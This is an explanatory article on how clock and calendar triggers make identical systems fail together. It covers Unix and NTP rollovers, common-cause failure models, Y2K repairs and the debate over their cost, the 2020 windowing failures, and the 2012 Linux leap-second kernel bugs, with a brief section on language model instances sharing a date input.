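# Clock and calendar events that make identical systems fail at the same time

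## How can a clock make identical systems fail together?

Some computer faults lie dormant for years and then cause trouble at a particular moment, because the software depends on a date, a time of day or a count of elapsed seconds. Such a moment is a time trigger. Most faults strike scattered machines, but a time trigger can set off the same fault in thousands or millions of machines at once, because they run the same software and their clocks show nearly the same time. The best-known case is the year 2000 problem, in which programs that stored years as two digits could take 2000 for 1900. Leap seconds, which are occasionally added to civil time to keep it close to the Earth's rotation, stopped servers in 2012 and 2016. Receivers for the Global Positioning System (GPS) have shown dates almost twenty years off after the system's week counter returned to zero. Language models raise a related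 question, because all running copies of a model are identical and many receive today's date in their input.

### How a computer keeps time

A computer stores the time as the number of seconds (or smaller units) since a chosen starting moment, called the epoch. Linux and other descendants of the Unix operating system count from the start of 1970. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to correct their clocks over the internet, counts from the start of 1900 (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010, *Network Time Protocol Version 4*). The computer calculates the calendar date from this number. The Linux Programmer's Manual page *clock_getres, clock_gettime, clock_settime* gives a sample reading of 1,585,985,459 seconds, which is 18,356 days, 7 hours, 30 minutes and 59 seconds after the epoch, or the morning of 4 April 2020.

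The count is stored in a field of limited size. Eight bits can hold the numbers 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 returns the field to 0. If the program treats the eight bits as a number that can be negative, the range is −128 to 127, and adding one to 127 gives −128. Either event is called a rollover. The seconds field in an NTP timestamp has 32 bits, enough for about 136 years, so a count that began in 1900 rolls over in 2036. Mills and colleagues list the count for the start of 8 February 2036 as 63,104 seconds, so the rollover occurs about seventeen and a half hours earlier, on the morning of 7 February UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the world's common civil time scale).

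A rollover does no harm by itself. Suppose an eight-bit counter reads 250 at one moment and 3 a little later. Subtraction gives 3 − 250 = −247, which in eight-bit arithmetic is the same as 9, and nine ticks is indeed the time that has passed. Trouble starts when a program compares the two readings to see which came later, because 3 is smaller than 250 and the order comes out backwards. It also starts when a program turns the 3 into a calendar date without any record of how often the counter has filled: the date then lands a full cycle in the past. NTP relies on subtraction, and for that reason Mills and colleagues expect correct results across the 2036 rollover, provided that the client's clock starts out within 68 years of the server's. A draft of the next version, the IETF's *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2025), also sends the number of the current cycle along with the time, which extends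 the unambiguous range from 136 years to about 35,000. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards.)

Most computers keep more than one clock. The wall clock gives the civil date and time, and an administrator or a network correction can set it forwards or backwards. The monotonic clock only moves forward, and programs use it to measure how long something took. On Linux, it counts the seconds since the machine started, excluding time spent suspended, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual. Its reading alone is not enough to work out the date.

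Programmers can easily confuse the wall clock with the monotonic clock. In an example from engineers at Meta, a short Go program notes the time, does some work, notes the time again and subtracts the first time from the second. If the wall clock goes back by a second in between and the work took less than a second, the result is a negative duration, and any later step that cannot handle a negative number fails. Go now mostly guards against this by using a monotonic clock. This kind of fault can remain in code indefinitely because the wall clock almost always moves forward.

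### Where the machines get the time

A computer's clock drifts and needs regular correction, which comes from shared sources. In NTP, primary servers take the time from a reference clock, such as a GPS receiver, and pass it to secondary servers, which pass it to other computers. Each client polls its servers at intervals of 16 seconds to 36 hours. Mills and colleagues give the precision as a few tens of milliseconds even at the longest interval, so two machines on different continents will normally reach midnight UTC within a fraction of a second of each other.

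There are far fewer time sources than devices that use them. According to *IPv6 Hitlists at Scale* (2023), Windows machines query a Microsoft server name by default, Apple devices an Apple one, and Android phones since version 8 a Google one. Small connected devices and other machines that run Linux mostly use the NTP Pool, a group of more than 15,000 servers, many of them run by volunteers. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (Rye and Beverly, 2026) cites a measurement at one of the root servers of the internet's naming system, in which the Pool accounted for 71% of the queries for time services.

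A shared time source can go wrong. On 6 December 2025 a single caesium clock failed at the Gaithersburg campus of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the time stepped by about −10 milliseconds. The clock fed all the internet time servers on the campus, as NIST's notice *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (2025) explains, so having several servers gave no protection. A backup clock does protect against this. When backup power failed at NIST's Boulder site later that month, staff used a backup time scale to bring the signal back to within a few nanoseconds of UTC, according to the *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025).

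An NTP client can protect itself against a bad time source by querying several servers, comparing their answers and discarding those that disagree with the majority (called "falsetickers" in the standard). This works well if the servers do not all depend on the same clock. It does not protect against a software fault triggered at a particular time, because in that case every source is right. The more closely the machines' clocks are synchronised, the closer together the machines fail.

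### Why spare machines do not help

In engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the field still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of study. The definition they consider perhaps the most comprehensive, which Smith and Watson proposed in 1980, excludes cascades, in which one machine fails and its load then brings down the next. This exclusion matters for clocks because operators can stop a cascade by cutting the connections between machines, but machines with the same time trigger fail whether or not they are connected.

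Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the defect that engineers would have to correct to prevent the failure. The coupling factor is what the components have in common that exposes them all to that defect, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location. With a time trigger, the root cause is the faulty line of code, and the coupling factor is the shared software together with the shared time.

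Redundancy, the practice of running spare copies so that one can take over from another, depends on the copies failing at different times. Take three servers, each of which has a probability of 0.001 of failing in some period. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

All three then fail together with a probability of one in a billion. To allow for shared causes, K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common part, and β is the common part's share of the total:

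λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), β = λ(common) / λ

The model assumes that a common-cause failure takes out every component in the group. If q is the probability that one server fails, the probability that all three fail is therefore roughly

[(1 − β) × q]³ + β × q

If 5% of failures have a shared cause, then β = 0.05. The first term is 0.00095 cubed, a little under one in a billion, and the second is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Their sum is about 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000, which is 50,000 times the figure for independent failures. A fourth server would reduce the first term to below one in a trillion but would not change the second. After the first spare or two, only reducing q or β lowers the total by much.

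The 5% figure is illustrative, not measured. It is the top of the 0.5% to 5% range that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives for the computing part of such a system. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary and are unexplained. The broad result does not depend on the exact figure. The course notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) take ten components, each with a failure probability of 0.01, and set β at only 1%. This raises the probability that all ten fail from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁴. A failure of all ten is then about fifty times as likely as a failure of exactly four, which someone who had only ever seen one or two components fail would have no reason to expect.

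Even this model understates the risk from time triggers. It assumes that failures occur at random at a steady rate, and its β averages over every kind of failure, from worn-out disks to bad code. But the chance that a time trigger makes a given machine fail is zero before the date and close to one on the date if the machine has the fault. The risk therefore depends on how likely the software is to contain the fault. If that chance is one in a thousand and all three servers run the same software, the chance that all three fail on the date is also about one in a thousand, so the two spares do not reduce the risk.

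Physical separation, a standard defence, does not help, since the date is the same in another building. Using different software in each server can help if the programs do not share the same mistake. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid this because it makes systems more complex and maintenance errors more likely.

### Why a staged release does not catch it

Software companies often release updates in stages to avoid shipping the same fault to everyone. They update perhaps 1% of the machines first, watch for crashes, and update the rest if none appear. This works well for ordinary faults. Suppose a new fault crashes a machine about once in every 1,000 hours of running. A first group of 100 machines runs for a total of 2,400 hours in a day, so the chance of seeing at least one crash that day is about 91%. A larger group or a longer wait raises the chance further.

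Suppose instead that the fault causes a crash only when the clock reaches 1 September. The company updates the first 1% of its machines on 1 March and finishes the rest by 15 March. The first group passes every check on the first day. It would also have passed with ten thousand machines and a month of monitoring, because the condition for the crash has not yet occurred anywhere. On 1 September all the updated machines fail together, so updating some of them two weeks earlier gives the company no warning. Going back to the previous version may not help, because after six months without a crash, several older versions may contain the same fault.

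Staging limits the damage if the date falls in the middle of the release, because machines still waiting for the update keep working. Otherwise the fault stays hidden unless someone reads the code closely or sets a test machine's clock forward. *Common Cause Failures* rates design flaws shared by all components as very hard to anticipate and says they usually have no precursors. Time triggers are a partial exception because the date of a rollover is often public decades ahead, as with 2036, even when nobody has a list of the programs that will mishandle it.

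### Which clock sets the moment

How closely the failures coincide depends on the clock that the faulty code uses.

Some triggers follow local time. Midnight on 1 January reaches Auckland eighteen hours before New York, so a fault triggered by the local date moves west with the time zones, as people expected of the year 2000 problem. Operators further west then have some hours to watch what happens and prepare. They cannot always depend on this warning, because many companies set their servers to UTC wherever the machines are, and code scheduled for midnight then runs at the same instant in Sydney and Dublin.

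Triggers that follow UTC occur everywhere at the same moment. A leap second comes at the end of a UTC day, which is nine in the morning in Tokyo and early evening in New York. The GPS week counter follows its own time scale, but it also changes everywhere at once because the satellites broadcast it worldwide.

The remaining triggers depend on how long a device has been running. If a counter starts at zero when the machine starts and fills after fifty days, each machine fails fifty days after its own start. When start dates are scattered, the failures are too, and a spare can usually take over, as with independent failures. Machines fail together only if they started together, which is less rare than it might seem. A power cut can restart every machine in a building, an update can restart a whole fleet in one night, and the redundant units inside a single device often share a power switch.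 On Linux, machines that started together can still fail at different times if they sleep for different lengths of time, because the monotonic clock stops counting during sleep.

A staged release helps somewhat when the fault comes from a counter that starts at restart. If installing the update restarts the machine, the first group to get it fails first, ahead of the rest by the number of days between their updates. Restarting each machine before its counter fills is a crude remedy, but it doesn't prevent faults triggered by a calendar date.

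### Language models as identical systems

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed during use. A company that offers a model to the public runs many copies of it at once, called instances. All instances of a model share the same weights, which makes them a strong case of what Rausand and Lundteigen call the same software. Two instances can still give different answers because they receive different conversations and the choice of each word usually involves some chance.

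A model's weights contain no clock, and its training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Information about the present therefore has to reach the model as text. Today's date often appears in the system prompt, the text that the company or developer places before the user's message. It can also come from the chat template, code shipped with the model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Some templates get the date from the computer's clock and insert it. Either way, a great many instances of the same model can receive the same date line on the same day.

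## What did the year 2000 repairs do, and were they needed?

In the second half of the 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might fail when the year 2000 began. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. More than 25 years later, people still disagree about whether that was because the repairs worked or because the danger had been small all along.

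### The two-digit year

Early programmers stored the year 1968 as 68 because memory was expensive and much of the data sat on punched cards with only 80 columns. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had never expected them to last more than a few years. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, quotes him in the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Programmers kept using two-digit years after memory became cheaper because new programs had to exchange data with old ones, as the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

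A program that holds only two digits takes the century to be 19. While both dates lie in the 1900s, subtraction gives the right answer: someone born in 1965 turns 34 in 1999, and 99 − 65 = 34. For a child born in 1995, the calculation for the year 2000 is

00 − 95 = −95

and a program that drops the minus sign makes the child 95 years old. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin made this mistake and refused some employees a subsidy for families with children.

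Interest calculations fail in the same way. A loan of $1,000 at 5% simple interest earns $350 between July 1998 and July 2005. With two-digit years, the program calculates 05 − 98 = −93, so it charges interest for 93 years ($4,650) or, if it keeps the minus sign, credits the borrower with that amount. A video shop in New York State billed one customer $91,250 for a film, the charge for a hundred years at $2.50 a day.

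Comparisons fail too, because 00 is smaller than 99. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its system treated that recording as the latest. A payment card that expired in 00 could look almost a century out of date.

Personal computers had a related fault in their clocks. The battery-powered clock chip advanced only the last two digits of the year, and a separate memory location held the century, normally 19. Some machines corrected the century at the new year, but others were left with the year 1900. The DOS operating system rejected any date before 1980 and replaced it with a default date in 1980. This probably explains why an energy-management computer in a federal building in Chicago showed 4 January 1980.

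Some of these faults appeared before 1 January 2000, because a program can fail as soon as it handles a date in 2000. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, gives an example in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) from a bank where he worked in 1986. His manager predicted that the new accounting software would fail first on 180-day deposits, 180 days before the new year, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on ordinary accounts. In December 1999, card machines in British shops began to reject valid cards because their software looked four working days ahead. Year 2000 failures were therefore less synchronized than those caused by a counter rollover. They were spread over several years, with a cluster at the new year.

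### How programmers repaired it

The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity permanently, but programs, files and databases all had to change together, along with the systems of any company that exchanged data with them. No single tool could make all the changes. The Senate committee reported more than 500 programming languages in use and an estimated 36 million programs. Finding the dates was also hard. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who served on several technical committees at the time, told Slate that a single company sometimes stored and processed dates in hundreds of different ways.

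A cheaper method, called windowing, left the two digits alone and had the program work out the century. Programmers chose a pivot date, the limit that decides which century an ambiguous year belongs to. With the pivot at 20, the rule is:

if yy < 20, the year is 2000 + yy; otherwise it is 1900 + yy

With this repair, the child born in 95 has an age of 2000 − 1995 = 5. O'Gara (2020) quotes a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 got it. Connected systems must use the same pivot. If one company sets it at 20 and a supplier at 50, the first company's system reads 25 as 1925 and the supplier's reads it as 2025. The repair also fails for dates past the end of the window, unless the programmer makes the pivot move forward with the current date. Some GPS receivers also use a pivot date, to choose between cycles of the week counter.

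Some operators turned the clock back. Setting it back 28 years keeps weekdays and leap years matched to the true year. The machine then prints the wrong year, which is a problem on an invoice but may not matter on a pump controller. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee wrote that most repairs outside the United States were rollbacks of this kind, which their owners would later have to replace.

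Many companies bought new systems instead. Thomas says that most could not resist adding new features, so projects ran late and the fixed deadline cut testing short. Cambridge University was also replacing the accounting system that its departments used to pay suppliers, but the new one was not going to be ready in time, so staff patched the old one.

Repairs could also create faults. The Pentagon could not process any data from a group of intelligence satellites for two and a half hours from midnight Greenwich Mean Time. Thomas attributes the failure to a faulty year 2000 fix.

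### Testing with the clock set forward

Because the date was known, engineers could test a machine in advance by setting its clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999. In a test of the Millennium Dome's systems in London, so many error messages appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. Chrysler closed an assembly plant in 1997 and set its clocks to that date. The security system then blocked anyone from entering or leaving, and the time clocks needed for payroll stopped working. In 1998, a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same kind of test on a reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down.

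Thomas collected these stories from other people's accounts, and people repeat a story like Chrysler's because it is dramatic. The food company Kraft gave less dramatic but more useful figures. It tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates in some way. Of those 83, 4% had a fault, or about three of the 832. Kraft still treated every controller as critical, because it had to destroy any food it could not confirm was properly cooked.

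Some systems could not be tested this way. An operator cannot stop a national power grid to see what its dispatching computers will do at midnight, and some electricity experts told Anderson that this made large central systems the main weakness. Testing a live system is also risky. The 911 emergency system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during year 2000 tests on 29 December 1999. Connections between companies were hard to test because a computer set to 2000 cannot exchange realistic data with a partner whose clock still shows 1999. For chips inside purchased equipment, most owners had to rely on the manufacturer. Anderson describes hundreds of British hospitals and research institutes writing to the same suppliers and getting evasive replies, apparently drafted by lawyers.

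A clock test reveals a crash at once, but it reveals a wrong number only if someone checks the result. The most harmful fault described in Thomas's lecture produced wrong numbers. Nine British hospitals used a laboratory program called PathLAN, which had worked without trouble for ten years. From January 2000 it miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, which affected their estimated risk of Down's syndrome because the estimate depends on age. More than 150 women received wrong results, and women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. No one discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

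In an earlier failure, a few hours' warning helped one of two aluminium plants that ran the same software. The software calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero, which the program could not handle, and the first plant shut down with damage to its equipment. Staff at the sister plant in Tasmania heard the news in time to override the system by hand. The account that Thomas quotes places the first plant in Western Australia in one sentence and in New Zealand in another. New Zealand is more likely, because midnight arrives there two hours before it reaches Tasmania, while Western Australia is three hours behind Tasmania.

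### What happened on the night

The United States treated the date change as a possible disaster with a known starting time. Between 175 and 200 people staffed a federal coordination centre, which rated each sector of the economy green, yellow or red. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put about 800 employees on duty. Emergency managers were on duty in all 50 states, which according to the Senate committee was the first time this had happened in anticipation of a single hazard. Companies kept extra technicians on site, and some switched equipment to manual operation.

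The committee counted hundreds of faults but none that caused serious disruption. Several fit the pattern of a common-cause failure. Seven of the eight computers that the Navajo Nation's police used to dispatch officers failed, and the police worked by hand until technicians fixed the computers on 19 January. Thomas lists wind-shear alert systems that failed at airports in six US cities, from Tampa to Denver, all at the date change. Technicians restarted the computers at each site, and the last was working again in just over two hours. A weather display system used by pilots' briefing stations failed at 16 locations about ten minutes into the new year. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. Having someone on the spot who could restart the equipment kept the failures short.

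The committee compiled its list from news services and other sources that it considered reliable, but it could not verify every incident or confirm that the date had caused each one. Some reports at the time described worse failures than the list supports. Thomas repeats a claim of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, whereas the committee's entries for nuclear plants mostly concern monitoring and other non-safety systems. Official reports probably left incidents out. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international centre tracking the problem, although reliable news services had reported some in many of those countries.

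In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and lifts, would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the prediction to 0.001%, or 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000.

### Was the money needed?

The usual figure for US spending, $100 billion, is a Commerce Department estimate that covers both government and business. The committee gives the federal share as $8.5 billion in one place and $8.34 billion in another. One research firm put the national total at $134 billion and another put it at $150 billion to $225 billion, so even the cost is uncertain by a factor of about two. The often-repeated worldwide figure of $500 billion came from a *Newsweek* journalist.

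The committee concluded that the expense had been necessary. It was hardly neutral, having spent almost two years urging companies to make the repairs, but few people who have written on the subject are. Thomas had sold repair services, and the economist John Quiggin, of the University of Queensland, had publicly predicted in 1999 that the problem would turn out to be minor.

Quiggin (2005) argues in detail in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. He accepts that the faults were real, but his alternative was to "fix on failure", which meant repairing the few systems that must run continuously and leaving the rest until they broke, as companies do with most software faults. His main evidence is a comparison between countries. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and repairs there were limited to critical systems. Eastern Europe almost ignored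 the matter. Neither suffered noticeably more than Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin adds that if old code was the danger, countries that depended on old mainframes should have fared worst.

He also argues that the outcome was predictable by the middle of 1999. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year, and no critical system had failed. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, about half as many as in 2000, so the absence of critical failures suggested that there would be none in 2000 either. This is a good argument against a sudden collapse, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened without repairs, because many of the critical systems that got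 through 1999 had already been repaired.

Quiggin attributes the spending to incentives. Managers who skipped the repairs risked blame, and in the United States a lawsuit, for any breakdown in January, while those who overspent risked nothing because a quiet New Year could always be credited to the repairs. This explanation fits the location of the largest campaigns, which were in English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common.

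Anderson, who took part in the work, reached a similar view and published it three weeks before the date. In July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%. He then helped to survey more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge, covering everything from hospital laboratories to student kitchens. None of the faults would have seriously affected the university's operations if left until January. If an electronic entry system failed, for example, staff could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He concluded that most of the effort had been wasted. But the survey also found major equipment, including medical scanners, that would have failed if the manufacturers had not supplied patches. His former bank also eventually had to spend a very large sum on its accounting software.

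The committee offers several explanations for why countries that prepared little had few reported failures. Foreign governments and companies did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. They could use tools and experience developed elsewhere, and multinational firms repaired their own plants abroad and pressed local suppliers to follow. Staff on standby fixed some of the remaining faults before anyone reported them. The evidence that tools made repairs easier is fairly strong. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Experts expected the cost to exceed $4 by 1998, but automatic tools cut it to a few cents.

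The Center also disputed that the late starters had spent so little. Its figures for 1999, which Thomas reproduces, work out to about $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy. Telephone lines are a crude proxy for the number of computers, but the figures suggest that Italy did spend money on repairs, at about half the American rate. Bulgaria, at $2 on the Center's index, supports Quiggin's argument better.

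Quiggin disputed the idea that countries could benefit from repairs made elsewhere. He argued that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, checking them in America would have done nothing for Italy, and that if relying on others' repairs did work, Australia should have done it too. His first argument overlooks how much software Italy and America shared. When a manufacturer corrects a fault in a product sold worldwide, the correction can reach users in both countries equally easily. The shared software that makes machines fail together also lets one repair serve all of them, though this does not help a bank with programs that its own staff wrote. The second argument is harder to answer. Somebody had to make the repairs first, and the Center says that the early starters were those who depended most on computers and could not risk waiting. A smaller country might well have saved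 money by letting them go first.

The sceptics were largely right about embedded chips. Quiggin reasoned that designers were unlikely to make a device depend on a date that changing the battery could erase. However, the tests that supported him cost money and did not come until the last months of 1999.

The two sides have since moved closer than their headlines suggest. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that systems which critically needed exact dates deserved the effort. Thomas admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. They still disagree about the large group of systems in between, which handle payrolls, bills, stock control and laboratory records. Repairing these after they fail is practical if they fail one at a time, but much harder if thousands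 fail in the same week and every owner needs the same few programmers. A reader who had worked on Queensland's laboratory systems made this point in reply to Quiggin's essay, noting that blood samples spoil, so even a short stoppage across many laboratories leaves a backlog that staff must clear urgently. His team's review also found an unrelated fault in a file with room for only nine digits of the Unix second count, which would have failed when the count reached ten digits in September 2001.

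Kappelman guesses that 80% to 90% of the money was well spent, but no one has the data to check this. Checking it would require knowing how many systems of each kind were left unrepaired, how many of those failed and what each failure cost. Governments closed their year 2000 offices within months without collecting these figures, and companies had no reason to publish their faults. The cost of the repairs is also unclear, because some of the money went on new computers that companies would have bought a few years later anyway. The record supports repairing critical systems in advance, but it is too incomplete to show whether the remaining repairs prevented more damage than they cost.

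### The repairs that expired in 2020

A program with its pivot at 20 reads the two-digit year 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920. Some of these programs were still running twenty years after the original scare. The clearest example is Splunk, which many large companies use to look for errors in their computer systems. In November 2019 its makers found that it was vulnerable to the 2020 date change, and they sent out a fix the same week, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020). Splunk's users included 92 of the 100 largest US companies, so the fault could have affected nearly all of them on the same day, but its makers found it early enough for one fix to serve them all.

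Other failures that January are harder to attribute to windowing. The wrestling video game *WWE 2K20* stopped working at midnight on 1 January, and its developers issued a fix within 24 hours. The game was only a few months old, so a repair made in 1999 could have caused the failure only if the developers had reused old code. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) reports that a clock fault stopped thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus from printing receipts, but the company did not say what caused the fault.

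New York's parking meters got the most attention. They stopped accepting cards at the start of January because, according to the city's transport department, the manufacturer had never changed the payment software's end date of 1 January 2020. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* cautions that outsiders don't know whether this was a leftover of the year 2000 repairs or a lapse in maintenance. The city's 14,000 meters failed together, and the repair was slow. Steinberg reports in *Y2K-Type Bug Hits New York City And Various Businesses* that a technician had to visit each one in person.

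Thomas had warned in 2017 that no one knew how many systems would fail as their date windows ran out. Programmers also chose pivots other than 20. The start-up software of some personal computers treats the years 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079, which delays the same mistake until 2080.

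## Why did one added second stop servers in 2012 and 2016?

Programmers get about six months' notice of a leap second, compared with decades for the year 2000, and many never hear of it. The leap second at the end of 30 June 2012 left Linux servers in many countries running at full load without doing useful work. The one at the end of 31 December 2016 caused a smaller failure at Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites and answers address lookups for other businesses. Both failures began when the wall clock went back by a second, but the faulty code was in different places and handled the error differently.

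### The second that Unix cannot count

The Earth rotates less steadily than atomic clocks tick, so time measured by its rotation slowly drifts from atomic time. Since 1972, timekeepers have added a second to UTC whenever the gap approached 0.9 seconds, according to International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds*. They have done so 27 times, most recently in 2016. A clock that handles the extra second correctly goes from 23:59:59 to 23:59:60 and then to 00:00:00.

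Unix has no number for 23:59:60. As APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* explains, the Unix count is not really the number of seconds since the start of 1970. It is 86,400 times the number of days since then, plus the seconds since midnight. The convenience for programmers is that adding 86,400 always gives the same time tomorrow. But a day with a leap second has 86,401 seconds, so the system has to use one number twice:

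| UTC | Unix count |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:59.0 | 1483228799.0 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:59.5 | 1483228799.5 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60.0 | 1483228799.0 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60.5 | 1483228799.5 |
| 1 January 2017, 00:00:00.0 | 1483228800.0 |

The count goes backwards only when it includes fractions of a second. A log from a Linux server that night has one entry at 1483228799.942 and the next at 1483228799.020, so subtracting the timestamps puts the later event 0.92 seconds before the earlier one.

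Repeating the last second of the day is common but not universal. ACM Queue's *The Bike Shed* lists two other methods, repeating the first second after midnight and stopping the clock for a second. It adds that no standard specifies which to use.

### What went wrong in Linux in 2012

An NTP server announces a leap second in advance, and the client's NTP program then sets a flag in the kernel, the core of the operating system. At midnight UTC, a Linux kernel with this flag set moves the wall clock back one second. The 2012 fault was in the kernel's high-resolution timers, which wake programs after short waits; the clock change itself worked correctly.

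John Stultz, a developer who works on Linux's timekeeping code, posted a diagnosis on the kernel mailing list less than a day after the leap second. *Potential fix for leapsecond caused futex issue* (Stultz, 2012) explains that the timers keep their own record of the offset they need to calculate wall-clock time. The kernel should call clock_was_set to update this record whenever the clock changes. The leap-second code changed the clock without calling that function, so the timers then ran one second ahead of the wall clock.

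Suppose that ten seconds after midnight a program requests a wait of half a second, until 00:00:10.5. The time in the timers' record is already 00:00:11.0, so the wait ends immediately. A one-minute wait would end after 59 seconds, which hardly anyone would notice. But many server programs repeatedly pause for a fraction of a second and then check whether any work has arrived. When every pause ends immediately, this loop runs as fast as the processor allows and uses all of the processor's time.

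Many of these loops used a futex, a Linux mechanism that lets a program's threads (parts that run side by side) wait for one another. Java and the MySQL database rely on it, and Stultz also lists the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird mail program. *F-ckin Leap Seconds, how do they work?* (Horstmann-Allen, 2012) quotes a message from Matthew Palmer, who described the same behavior from an operator's side. He wrote that threads woke, found that they could not continue, went back to sleep and woke again at once.

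The timers stayed wrong after the leap second until someone set the clock. Operators found that they could fix a machine by setting its clock to the time it already showed, because that made the kernel call the function it had skipped. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, had the same problem on its own servers and confirmed on its bug tracker, Launchpad, that the fix worked without a restart. Restarting only the overloaded program could not fix the fault, because the wrong offset was in the kernel.

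Stultz's repair made the kernel call clock_was_set at every leap second. The function contacts every processor, which is unsafe at the point where the kernel updates its clock, so the final version delays the call slightly. The developers also made the timers fetch a fresh offset each time they run, so that a forgotten call would do less harm.

Kernel developers had tested leap seconds the week before and noticed nothing. When one of them, Dave Jones, asked on the list what the tests had missed, Stultz replied that they had probably triggered the fault. But a tester would have noticed it only by seeing timers tied to the wall clock fire a second early, or by running a program that made short waits in a loop. A test machine therefore needs to run the same programs as the real servers while its clock steps past midnight, and someone has to watch the processor load as well as look for crashes.

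### The machines that froze

Some machines stopped responding altogether, in a few cases before the leap second arrived. Stultz could not reproduce these hangs at first, and his first fix did not address them. By 17 July he had traced them to a different fault. *3.0-stable: Fix for leapsecond deadlock & hrtimer/futex issue* (Stultz, 2012) describes this fault as the rarer of the two.

In the older kernels, setting the leap-second flag made the kernel schedule a timer for midnight while holding a lock on the clock's data. The lock stopped other code from reading the time halfway through a change. If no other timer was due sooner, the kernel had to reprogram the timer hardware, which required reading the current time. The read had to wait for the lock to be released, but the same code held the lock, so the wait never ended. This also explains the early freezes, since the flag can be set hours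 before midnight.

Newer kernels already had a fix for a related form of this fault. Stultz wrote that he should have copied it to the older kernels at the time, but had mistakenly believed they were safe. The fix also made the monotonic clock jump at a leap second, which the developers had to correct with another patch.

An earlier leap second, in January 2009, reportedly affected Sun's Solaris operating system and an Oracle product, according to *The inside story of the extra second that crashed the web*, which quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as saying, "Almost every time we have a leap second, we find something". One reason is that leap-second code seldom runs. A fault in it does not appear until the next leap second, often years later and after the surrounding code has changed, whereas ordinary timekeeping faults appear within minutes on millions of machines.

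### Reddit, Amadeus and the machines that escaped

Reddit was one of the best-known sites affected. Its staff blamed "Java/Cassandra issues" (Cassandra is a database written in Java) in a message quoted in *'Leap second' wreaks Internet havoc*. The kernel's timer fault had locked up the processors of Reddit's servers, according to *The inside story of the extra second that crashed the web*.

The leap second fell at 10 a.m. on Sunday in Sydney. Amadeus, which runs reservation and check-in systems for airlines, supplied both Qantas and Virgin Australia. *Please Look before you Leap a second (take down your servers edition)* (2012) quotes a report in *The Register* in which an Amadeus spokesman confirmed that a Linux kernel fault triggered by the leap second caused the company's outage, and said that staff worked around it within an hour. Bitdefender, a security company, counted at least 50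 delayed Qantas flights.

Mozilla, LinkedIn, Yelp, Foursquare and StumbleUpon also reported problems, but most of the internet kept working. In *Leaping Seconds*, Huston (2012) considered a newspaper headline about "global chaos" somewhat exaggerated.

Linux was running on a very large number of machines that night, and most of them showed no symptoms. A machine had to meet several conditions at once:

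- It needed a kernel with the fault. Stultz reproduced it in versions 2.6.32.59, 2.6.37 and 3.5-rc4, and thought it had probably been present since 2.6.22.
- It needed the leap-second flag, which normally came from NTP. Without the flag the kernel did not insert the second, and the machine simply ended up a second fast until something corrected its clock.
- It needed a running program that made short waits against the wall clock. Waits measured on the monotonic clock were unaffected.

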